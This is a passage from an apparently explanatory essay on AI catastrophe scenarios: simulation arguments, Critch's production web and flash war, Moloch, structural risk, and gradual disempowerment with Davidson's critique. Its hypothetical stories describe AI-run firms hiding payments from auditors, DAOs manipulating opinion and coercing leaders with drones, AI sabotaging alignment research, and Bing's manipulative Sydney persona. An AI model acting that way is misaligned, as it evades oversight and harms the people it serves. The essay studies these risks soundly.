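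Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly between his three possibilities, so he doesn't conclude that we are in a simulation. According to Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom later put the chance that we are in one at around 20 per cent. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better Than Simulation Arguments* argues against Bostrom's conclusions without relying on any principle of indifference.

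### Objections to the argument

A commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that a maximiser could use simplified models of a species, perhaps without any conscious beings, and still predict roughly which AI the species would build, just as engineers simulate cars without modelling every molecule. Another commenter replied that the simulator could save most of the computation by leaving out physical detail, but would have to model brains closely to find out what people decide. One reason Miller and Turchin give for why they might be wrong is that efficient simulations may contain no conscious observers.

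This objection weakens the claim about us far more than the claim about motives. Suppose one maximiser appears for every 1,000 civilisations that reach our stage, and it runs a million simulations. If all of them contain conscious people, R is 1,000 and almost everyone in our position is in a simulation. If only one in a million does, the share drops to about 0.1 per cent, but the maximiser still learns about its rivals.

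Game theory might replace simulation, but only if powerful rivals behaved in much the same way whatever they valued. Miller and Turchin concede that some result in game theory could make all superintelligences predictable to one another. The commenter who brought up single-celled organisms would prepare for war with an unknown superintelligence by building weapons and studying very advanced game theory. But game theory usually takes the players' goals as given, and the maximiser is trying to discover those goals.

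Expansion may also never lead to contact. Anders Sandberg and colleagues estimated a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek (2026) repeat the calculation in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* and get 26 per cent. They then exclude the most pessimistic assumptions, because these would have made our own existence too unlikely, and get 2.4 per cent. Many philosophers would reject this correction because they think that observers could only ever find that they exist, so their existence tells them nothing about how common life is. Even if other civilisations exist, they may be too far away to reach in an expanding universe.

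When contact is unlikely, simulations aren't always worth running, even if they take few resources. In the defence example, if the chance of meeting the rival is below one in three, the maximiser shouldn't build the defences even if 60 per cent of rivals are hostile, so no result from the simulations would change its decision.

One commenter objected that an aligned superintelligence expanding through space would also want to know whom it would meet, so the argument gives us little reason to think that the simulator is misaligned, like a paperclip maximiser. Miller and Turchin's best reply is that the world contains a great deal of suffering, which many people would think it wrong to create. But they also say that many apparent people may not be conscious, which makes it harder to tell how much of the suffering is real.

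Another commenter suggested that the simulators might want help with philosophy. They could watch how other civilisations approach the subject, look for blind spots in their own thinking and see whether advanced civilisations end up with the same values. The commenter found this motive more plausible than a wish to map rivals, because humans probably aren't clever enough to invent a kind of superintelligence that the simulators haven't already considered. Someone else asked why the simulators wouldn't share what they know, since that should lead to better philosophy. The answer was that they may worry that their own approach is wrong but so attractive that everyone who learned of it would adopt it.

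### Whether it should change what we do

Robert Miles, who had posted a similar idea, told Miller and Turchin that he doesn't take it very seriously. He distrusts anthropic reasoning and thinks the theory depends on too many assumptions. He also considers it "not really decision-relevant", because a simulation is most useful if it follows the same physics as the real world, so he would act much the same way whether or not he was in one.

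Tallinn gives two reasons for behaving as though we live in the real universe. First, the simulators presumably care about the results, so our actions can influence their world. Second, some of our copies may be in the physical universe, where their choices have enormous consequences, and they will do whatever we do.

Vladimir Nesov objects to counting copies. One possible world can contain many instances of your mind, for example because others in it are simulating you. These instances all make the same choice and together shape that one world, so he thinks we should count it once when deciding what to do, however many instances it contains. He would weigh each possible world by its probability, and he doubts that the probability of being at a particular place within a world means anything. If he is right, a million simulations don't make it a million times more important to act as though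 we are in one.

One commenter replied to Nesov that a maximiser studying aliens would simulate species that might exist, so there may be no real Earth for our choices to affect. Another thought that what causes a simulation to end could matter to the people inside it. Miller and Turchin predict that our simulation will end or reset once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or ensure they never build one. They addressed an open letter to the maximiser, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* (2025), offering human help with finding its blind spots and practising diplomacy.

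### What simulation requires

A system can gather resources without predicting anything. Bacteria, for example, spread through a dish of sugar without a model of the dish. But natural selection can't adapt them to a competitor that neither they nor their ancestors have encountered.

To prepare for an unknown rival in the way Miller and Turchin describe, a system has to model the future and use the results in deciding what to spend on weapons or offer in trade. The model could be crude, with nobody conscious in it. An economy of competing firms might employ thousands of forecasters and still fail to do this. If one firm's forecasters predicted a hostile encounter in a billion years, the economy's defences wouldn't change unless someone could persuade or force the other firms to pay for them.

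## Harmful optimisation with no agent in charge

An economy of rival firms might do a great deal of harm on Earth, even though it has no common plan and so would be bad at preparing for an encounter with aliens. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Critch, an AI researcher, thinks people who worry about extinction pay too much attention to individual systems and too little to the pressures those systems would work under.

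### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that involves many agents and tends to play out the same way whichever of them carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the person choosing the route at the front may be at the back ten minutes later, and the group still arrives.

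The group fits Flint's definition of an optimising system fairly well, since it still reaches its target after a disturbance. But the walkers all want to get to the restaurant, which makes this an easier case than an economy, where the participants may not want the outcome they are producing together.

Critch concludes from the walk that if you want one friend not to go, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to persuade her to leave the others. He suspects the same is true of AI. Aligning or shutting down a particular system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions they all operate under.

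Critch expects a robust process to contain a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects the process when it drifts off course. Among the walkers, the loop is that people notice they have fallen behind and catch up. In a market, the loop is competition. A firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers and investors, so it either speeds up or shrinks. Either way, more of the world's production comes from faster methods, and Critch worries that people are one of the slower ones.

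He advises against calling the process itself an agent, which he thinks would only add confusion. He also doesn't think all such processes are bad. Some organisations run dangerous equipment for years with very few accidents, and he attributes part of their success to routines and control loops of this kind.

### The production web

Critch's main story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can let the software manage their staff directly, and even settle quarrels. Firms that don't do this fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives.

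The most automated firms can negotiate faster and more inventively than the rest, and they begin to trade heavily with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and some 3D printers. Together these firms form the production web, which can run without outside input. One firm develops an engineering assistant whose work includes upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

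So far most people are probably better off, because the firms sell them a huge variety of goods at very low prices. But the firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, and auditors can no longer trace payments to see what is going on. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. Lawyers struggle to make a case against the firms, because competition cases depend on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

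By the time everyone agrees that the firms are working against human survival, their plants are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to satisfy anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch loosely describes each firm's objective as maximising production in its industry. The firm's true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters, which developers tuned to produce good business results when the software was new. In the story, competition removes human control, and the systems left in charge pursue something that only resembled what people wanted. Critics including Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman think the second problem explains most of the harm.

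### Changing who goes first

Critch then retells the story with different events along the way.

| Version | What firms automate first | How payments speed up | What governments do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management first | Managers' work | Firms switch to digital currencies | Struggle to follow what the firms are doing |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work | Firms switch to digital currencies | Struggle to follow what the firms are doing |
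| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Banks automate themselves | Demand detailed reports, then relax their rules |

In the engineering version, the first product is a coding assistant. Some companies use it to write software that negotiates deals, and a firm in the web later adds an assistant that decides what to build next, so management is automated last instead of first. In the version with adaptable banks, governments do respond, by requiring firms to explain how their spending will benefit society. But some countries attract the firms with looser rules, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or lose importance. When frightened citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

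All three versions end with human extinction. Critch argues that someone who noticed the pressure to produce could predict the loss of human control without knowing which profession would be automated first or whether the banks would keep up. Blocking one route might therefore achieve very little. For example, a law that protected managers' jobs might turn the first version into the second.

Because Critch wrote all the endings himself, the comparison explains what it would mean for an economy to be agent-agnostic but isn't evidence that real economies are. In every version, firms also face the same pressure, governments never reach an effective agreement, and nobody can read the machines' real objectives. A version in which the largest economies refused to trade with countries that had loose rules might end differently. Critch would probably agree, since he wants to change these conditions.

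### Faster versions

In the "flash war" scenario, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. Then a detection system malfunctions. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, it misinforms human officers, who obey public orders to retaliate. Everyone dies either way, so keeping humans in the loop doesn't help if they are committed to carrying out the threat. Critch accepts that better detectors would make such a war less likely, but the standing threats turned a technical fault into a catastrophe.

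He also tells a version of the production web that takes months. A company releases software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and keep a share of the profits. There are five DAOs after 30 days and dozens after 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They run anonymous news sites, give away houses and send armed drones to encourage heads of state to give up nuclear weapons. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until it runs out of resources. If none ran out, a single factory would become more than 60 million in ten days.

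This is less clearly a case of harm without an agent. The DAOs make plans, manipulate public opinion and agree to divide the planet into three sectors, much as three maximisers from the classic argument might. No single DAO is in charge, but misaligned planners do most of the damage. Critch grants that a single agent could build the same factories, but he thinks competition makes them more likely because it favours whoever can produce things fastest.

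### Moloch

Critch lists several people who had similar ideas before him. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) who keeps a system going if everybody in it hates it. His answer was "Moloch", an ancient god whose name the poet Allen Ginsberg had used for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name figuratively, because he thinks that talking about the system as if it were a person makes it more obvious that it isn't one.

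One of his examples is an island of rats that have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to look for more food, and slightly fewer of them die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any that tried to revive it would starve. If the rats could all agree to have fewer children, they could keep both art and food, but a group that did so alone would soon be outnumbered by the others.

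In the general case, competitors find something valuable that they can sacrifice for an advantage. Those who sacrifice it do well, and the others copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone is about as competitive relative to the rest as before, but the valuable thing is gone. This process is selection in Douglas's sense.

Alexander gives four reasons why the world isn't already much worse. Sometimes there are more resources than anyone is competing for. Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable, since exhausted workers don't produce much. Firms and politicians also have to satisfy customers, workers and voters. And people can coordinate through governments, professional bodies and social customs. A coffee grower in Ethiopia can't cut wages too far while he needs workers. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the workers lose that protection, even if the grower is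 no greedier than before. Alexander expects technology to weaken several of these restraints at once.

### The ascended economy

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) considers what would happen if businesses no longer needed people. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. Alexander then replaces the inventor and the chief executive with programs, the workers with robots and the shareholders with an automated fund. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change might make commercial sense, but after all of them nobody in the chain is getting anything they want.

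Such an economy could build mines, railways and even spaceships, and would look like a success in the growth statistics. Alexander uses two firms to illustrate how it might sustain itself. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could keep expanding even after they have no human customers left.

He then gives good reasons to doubt his own idea. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that did. There is no demand for a closed loop, so one should form only by accident. People also own the first companies, which own shares in others, so the profits should eventually reach people.

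His answer is that small errors might add up over a long chain. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the nearest human, and each layer served the next one slightly wrongly, the mine might be doing something quite different from what anyone wanted. For example, if each layer preserved 99 per cent (an invented figure) of the value of what it passed on, and the losses multiplied, about 37 per cent would survive a hundred layers. That assumes nobody corrects the errors, whereas real customers complain or buy from someone else.

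Critch's production web is a less accidental route to a closed loop, because automated firms would trade with each other for their speed. Critch doesn't really explain how the human shareholders lose their claim to the profits. Alexander doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a lone superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

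### Structural risk

Policymakers often divide the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division hides the ways technology can change people's incentives. They give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and ruled out partial mobilisation. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the war, but it could have done so without the railways malfunctioning or anyone misusing them.

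Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

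Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow, because if one skier hadn't set it off, another would have. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a follow-up that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, describes this as essentially the same idea as Critch's. The two ideas are close, but an avalanche has no control loop. A slope is usually safer once the snow has come down, whereas firms go on competing after the slowest of them has failed. Critch says Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't pay much attention to control loops, and his focus on them is probably his main addition to their work.

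Whittlestone and her co-author also warn against treating structural risk as a separate category, because accidents and crimes can have structural causes too. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can instead ask how much a particular risk would fall if people had different incentives.

### Two explanations and their remedies

Critch gives two explanations of the extinction in his stories. The first is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. The second is that competitive pressure to produce created processes that gradually excluded people from control and eventually caused their extinction. He thinks both are true, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

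Under the first explanation, the remedy would be to give every agent a strong enough preference against human extinction and loss of control. Under the second, it would be to reduce competitive pressure and get firms and countries to cooperate more. Critch wants both, but admits that more work is needed to determine how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

The flash war shows why it may be hard to separate fixing individual agents from fixing how they interact. Suppose Country A gave its detection system, or its officers, an overriding preference against killing everyone. They would refuse to retaliate, so this version of the war would never start. But Country A's threat to retaliate would no longer deter anyone who knew about the change, so its government might not dare to make it unless Country B did the same. Fixing each agent would then depend on an agreement between the two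 countries.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains it in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer, rather than particular companies. He would look at whether a market has monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators. He thinks the most likely disasters of this kind involve market failures that may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Such grounds would help with the legal gap in the production web, where low prices protect the companies from the courts. But antitrust could also make things worse, because breaking up a monopoly usually increases competition, and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to slow down.

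International agreements are harder still, because no authority stands above countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former Pentagon official Bob Work, who thought the United States would choose autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. To prevent this, countries would have to agree on limits, be able to detect violations and have a credible way to punish them. Countries have sometimes managed this, as with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences for a time.

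Structural explanations can also understate people's responsibility. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" sounds as though no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. For example, Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they chose to turn off the brake.

### Do firms always choose the most efficient method?

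One reviewer who admires Critch's post found a weakness in nearly all its stories. Critch assumes that a significant part of the economy can always make the most efficient change and always does. Real companies often don't, because a large company can stay inefficient for a long time without going bankrupt, and customers may turn against a company that replaces its staff. The reviewer expected that Critch could resolve most of these problems by working out the stories in more detail.

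How quickly automated firms could take over a market, and how hard it would be to stop them, depends on how large their advantage is. Suppose they start with a tenth of the market and grow by 4 per cent a year, while firms under human control grow by 2 per cent. The automated firms would need about 113 years to reach half the market. If they grew by 20 per cent a year, they would need less than 14 years. In the first case, a modest tax or a preference among customers for dealing with people could cancel the advantage. In the second, governments would have to act quickly and accept a real cost.

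In Critch's scenario, a few efficient, fast-growing firms would be enough if they could expand into every industry and nobody stopped them. But their advantage would have to last through several stages, from management to engineering to banking and regulation. A firm that saves money by automating its managers may gain nothing by automating its board, particularly if investors want someone they can sue.

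Alexander's argument about Moloch has met a similar objection. In *Perfect Competition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what people compete over. Since plenty of value remains, he concludes that competition is imperfect. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that much of his pessimism disappears if they are only 95 per cent selfish.

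These replies are convincing about the past but weaker about an economy without human workers, since competition has stayed imperfect partly because firms need people. An employee can refuse to do something cruel, do it badly, or tell a newspaper. The software that replaces her will do so only if someone has built it to, and a 5 per cent share of unselfishness among people may have little effect once they no longer do the work. Inefficiency doesn't necessarily benefit people either, because a company with no serious rivals could keep its human staff but could also ignore its customers.

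The objection is strongest against the final stage of the story. Firms might adopt management software because it is profitable and still have no commercial reason to keep producing until the air is unbreathable. Long before then, people would be willing to pay almost anything for clean air and water, and profit-seeking firms would want to sell them both. For the story to end as Critch tells it, people must first have run out of money or bargaining power.

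## How people could lose influence step by step

People could run out of money and bargaining power without anyone attacking them, if nobody needed their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions might carry on but gradually stop serving people, even if no AI is trying to seize power. The paper came out in January 2025, and a version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared that July at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

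People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think more of their influence comes from being needed. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and employed even if it doesn't care about them. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy in an economy that looks wealthy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, so depending on AI isn't necessarily disempowerment.

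### The economy

In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. These figures are connected because people mostly spend what they earn. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas bring coffee to office workers who can pay for it. If AI replaced all these workers, much less money would reach people, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

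Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. AI could learn the new tasks too. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) points out that motors replaced muscles, while electric communication made human brains more useful. This created a large middle class that processed information for big organisations, which may have helped democracy spread. He thinks AI most threatens the jobs people could do from home during the pandemic, including many that involve guiding large organisations.

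People could start handing control to AI because it performs well. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a financial firm's AI trades better than its rivals' staff, so the rivals buy AI as well. Later, a board overrules its AI and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have their legal powers, but using them against the AI's advice has become very expensive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but express human values less faithfully, economically important work could drift away from what people value while humans are still doing part of it.

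An early sign would be a fall in labour's share of national income, especially if AI systems were also making more of the big corporate decisions and spending more money unsupervised. Wages could be a misleading sign, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise while people do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse before automation is complete.

### Culture

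Culture here includes beliefs, customs, art and media. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as variants that compete to spread, and until now every idea has needed people to adopt it and pass it on. A useful recipe spreads because it benefits the people who cook it. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, though this limit is weak and many harmful ideologies have lasted.

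AI systems can already write, recommend content and discuss ideas, so an idea might eventually spread among them whether or not it benefited people. A small precedent is Sydney, a moody and manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, where they became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar character in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

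People would also have their own reasons to let AI into their lives. An AI companion can offer unlimited patience, which few friends have. Once much of public life runs through AI systems, anyone who avoids them misses out.

The signs to look for are the share of popular material that comes mainly from AI, and the number and depth of people's relationships with AI systems. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes culture as the entry point for the whole process and says recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Even if they have, this is weak evidence for this mechanism, because recommendation feeds still depend on human attention, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a culture that could do without it.

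### The state

Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey the law. Even a dictator needs guards who obey him. Rulers needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

AI could weaken each of these ties. Automated firms could supply the revenue. Surveillance systems could detect a protest before it began, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on protesters. Software could draft laws and decide cases, perhaps in terms that people couldn't understand without other software. The warning signs would be increasingly complex legislation, a growing role for AI in courts, policing and policy, and elections that have less effect on what governments do. The last matters most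 but is probably the hardest to measure. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future in which elections still take place and representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

In an invented example, a country's workers earn 60 billion dollars a year and its firms make 40 billion in profit. The government taxes both at 30 per cent. Automation then triples national income to 300 billion, but workers earn only 15 billion of it.

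| Billions of dollars a year, unless marked | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Extra tax from a training scheme that costs 1 billion and raises wages by a tenth | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Tax lost in a month-long general strike | 2.5 | 0.375 |

The government now has three times as much money and less reason to spend it on people. The training scheme used to bring in more than it cost but now loses money, so a finance minister who cared only about revenue would cancel it. Strikes also put much less pressure on the government. A month without workers would have stopped production in the old economy and cost the government a twelfth of its annual revenue, but in the new one the automated firms would keep going and it would lose less than half a per cent.

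Citizens can still vote for the training scheme, and the government can easily afford it. But automation has removed one of the reasons for having it, so the scheme now depends more on their votes.

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it lives on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues take such states as a precedent. People who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large literature in which scholars argue that states with oil are more likely to have autocratic governments, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth.

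The oil precedent has limits. There is good evidence that oil helps autocracies last, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so a country's institutions when the money arrives probably matter a great deal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so, exaggerates when it says that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but have very little say in how their country is run, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

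Automated firms also differ from oil wells because they can move. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a tax on data centres encourages companies to move their computing to another state or country. A government that depends on income from automated firms may therefore have to work harder to keep it than an oil state does. In another respect the comparison understates the danger, because oil states still need people to staff their ministries and guard their palaces, and AI could do those jobs.

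### Why one area might not rescue another

Voters could tax the automated firms, and governments could restrict manipulative media. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such checks would be enough, partly because the economy, culture and the state can influence one another for any purpose. For example, tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

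Protecting people in one area can make them more vulnerable in another. If the state replaces lost wages with a universal payment, people depend on the state for income just as the state comes to depend less on them. If the state polices AI propaganda, it gains power over what people believe. Giving voters more control over the state would help only if AI-made culture hadn't already changed what they vote for.

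*Policy myopia* adds that governments attend to emergencies, so they would hurry to help an industry in visible collapse but neglect a slow loss of influence that never produced a crisis. Competition between countries makes responding to such a loss even harder, as it does for the stricter governments in one of Critch's stories.

All these effects push in one direction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out the feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over new technologies, so he thinks a society wouldn't slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a social singularity.

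His objection makes a smooth decline much less likely, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. In the example above, a strike costs the government about twenty times as large a share of its revenue before automation as after it. Opposition would therefore work best early on, when wages may still be rising and people have the least reason to resist.

### Is this an optimiser?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if firms kept selling to people, media companies pursued attention and governments pursued security. Unlike Critch's production web, it doesn't require a closed machine economy or a single quantity that everyone maximises. Kulveit and colleagues count the production web as one form of gradual disempowerment.

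It is doubtful whether the general scenario describes an optimiser in Flint's sense, since much of the argument is about losing a system that returns to its target after disturbances. A government's need for human labour pushes it back towards its citizens' interests when it strays, a little like the sides of a bowl pushing a ball back to the bottom. Removing that need would let the government drift away from those interests, but wouldn't steer it towards any particular outcome.

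Parts of the scenario come closer to optimisation. Competition would still select firms for profit, ideas for how well they spread and states for power, and AI could make them all better at this. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to weaken attempts to restore human control, because firms gain more by evading rules that sacrifice more value. If so, the world might keep returning to a condition in which people have little influence. But that condition is a very broad target, which includes both futures where people live well and futures where they die out.

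A reform that restores human influence might last if institutions merely drift, but if competition keeps pulling them away from it, someone would have to keep defending the reform for as long as the pressure continued.

### Could owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group seize power, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He points out that people can lose their wages without losing their income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can use AI to invest it well. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may drive them down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. In the example above, the 285 billion dollars of profit still belongs to someone. Davidson accepts that it might belong to very few people,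 so he expects a dangerous concentration of power among humans but not the disempowerment of everyone.

In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that it is hard to own the right things during rapid change. His paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This is a good reason to expect ordinary savers to fall behind, but that would mainly help richer investors and wouldn't put capital in the hands of AI.

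Kulveit also said that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. But someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, while someone who had only savings to live on would have no fallback.

Two papers from 2026 look more closely at how income could reach people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* surveys policies for the whole transition, up to an economy where AI does all essential production, research and decision-making. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models an economy in which income shifts from labour to capital, which households, the state or foreigners may own. In the model, wealth taxes lead to avoidance and capital flight, but a state that taxes enough stays solvent whoever owns the capital, and can build an investment fund from its surpluses. A modelled state that promises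 a universal income on too narrow a tax base falls into runaway debt.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a rich automated economy could afford to support everyone. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that its government would stop wanting to. Davidson suggests giving everyone capital, paid for by taxes on AI, and requiring them by law to keep it invested and live on the returns. People would no longer depend on each year's government budget, but they would still need courts to uphold their ownership.

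He makes a similar point about politics. Voters could have AI advisers that represented their interests, and leaders could ask theirs whether they would lose power under current policies. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and a few chief executives could all receive truthful warnings and still fail to reach an agreement. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses letting AI agents act through a special kind of company, also treats politics as the main protection against this sort of disempowerment.

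Kulveit doubts that the people nominally in charge of an institution control it, and expects its AI to serve the institution rather than them. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. One commenter replied that kings didn't lose their power through a subtle process they failed to notice. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly to avoid the same fate. On this view, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one.

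Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own position. There might be around twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, so many parties who distrust each other would have to agree. One country's AI couldn't verify that another country's AI would keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code. The second country would refuse, for fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets. Leaders might also prefer AI that flattered them to AI that told them the truth. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still less worrying than power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup.

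### Whether the last stage needs misaligned AI

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave some people in control. He thinks all humans could lose power even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

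He also doubts that AI would stay mildly misaligned for long. While institutions slowly changed, people could have millions of AI systems research alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. If those systems were honest enough to make progress, alignment should keep improving. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would again come from AI that seeks power. He also allows for a middle case, in which AI never tries to take over but uses more than 99 per cent of the wealth it manages for things its owners don't value. Owners might tolerate this if doing without such AI would leave them even further behind.

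Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI fulfils what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees the scenario is mostly ruled out. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks the scenario is still possible. A media company's AI could meet the second standard while making videos that leave viewers worse off, and a government's AI could meet it while making the government less dependent on its citizens. His argument supports the claim that most people could lose influence without any AI disobeying its developer. It gives much less reason to think that the people who own and direct the systems would lose theirs too.

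## The reply that aligning each AI would prevent most of this

In Critch's production web story, the people who own the companies die along with everyone else. In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Vanessa Kosoy, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman objected that a company could kill its own shareholders only if the AI running it was already failing them. If they are right, aligning each AI would prevent much of the harm that Critch blames on competition.

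An AI has one-to-one alignment if it tries to do what its own user or owner wants. Paul Christiano calls this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The term describes what the AI is trying to do, so an aligned AI can still be bad at its job.

### Why nobody warns the board

Kosoy first said that the management assistants and DAOs don't serve their individual owners, and that Critch was therefore describing ordinary misalignment in many firms at once. Critch asked Kosoy to name one decision that proved this, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made the same decision.

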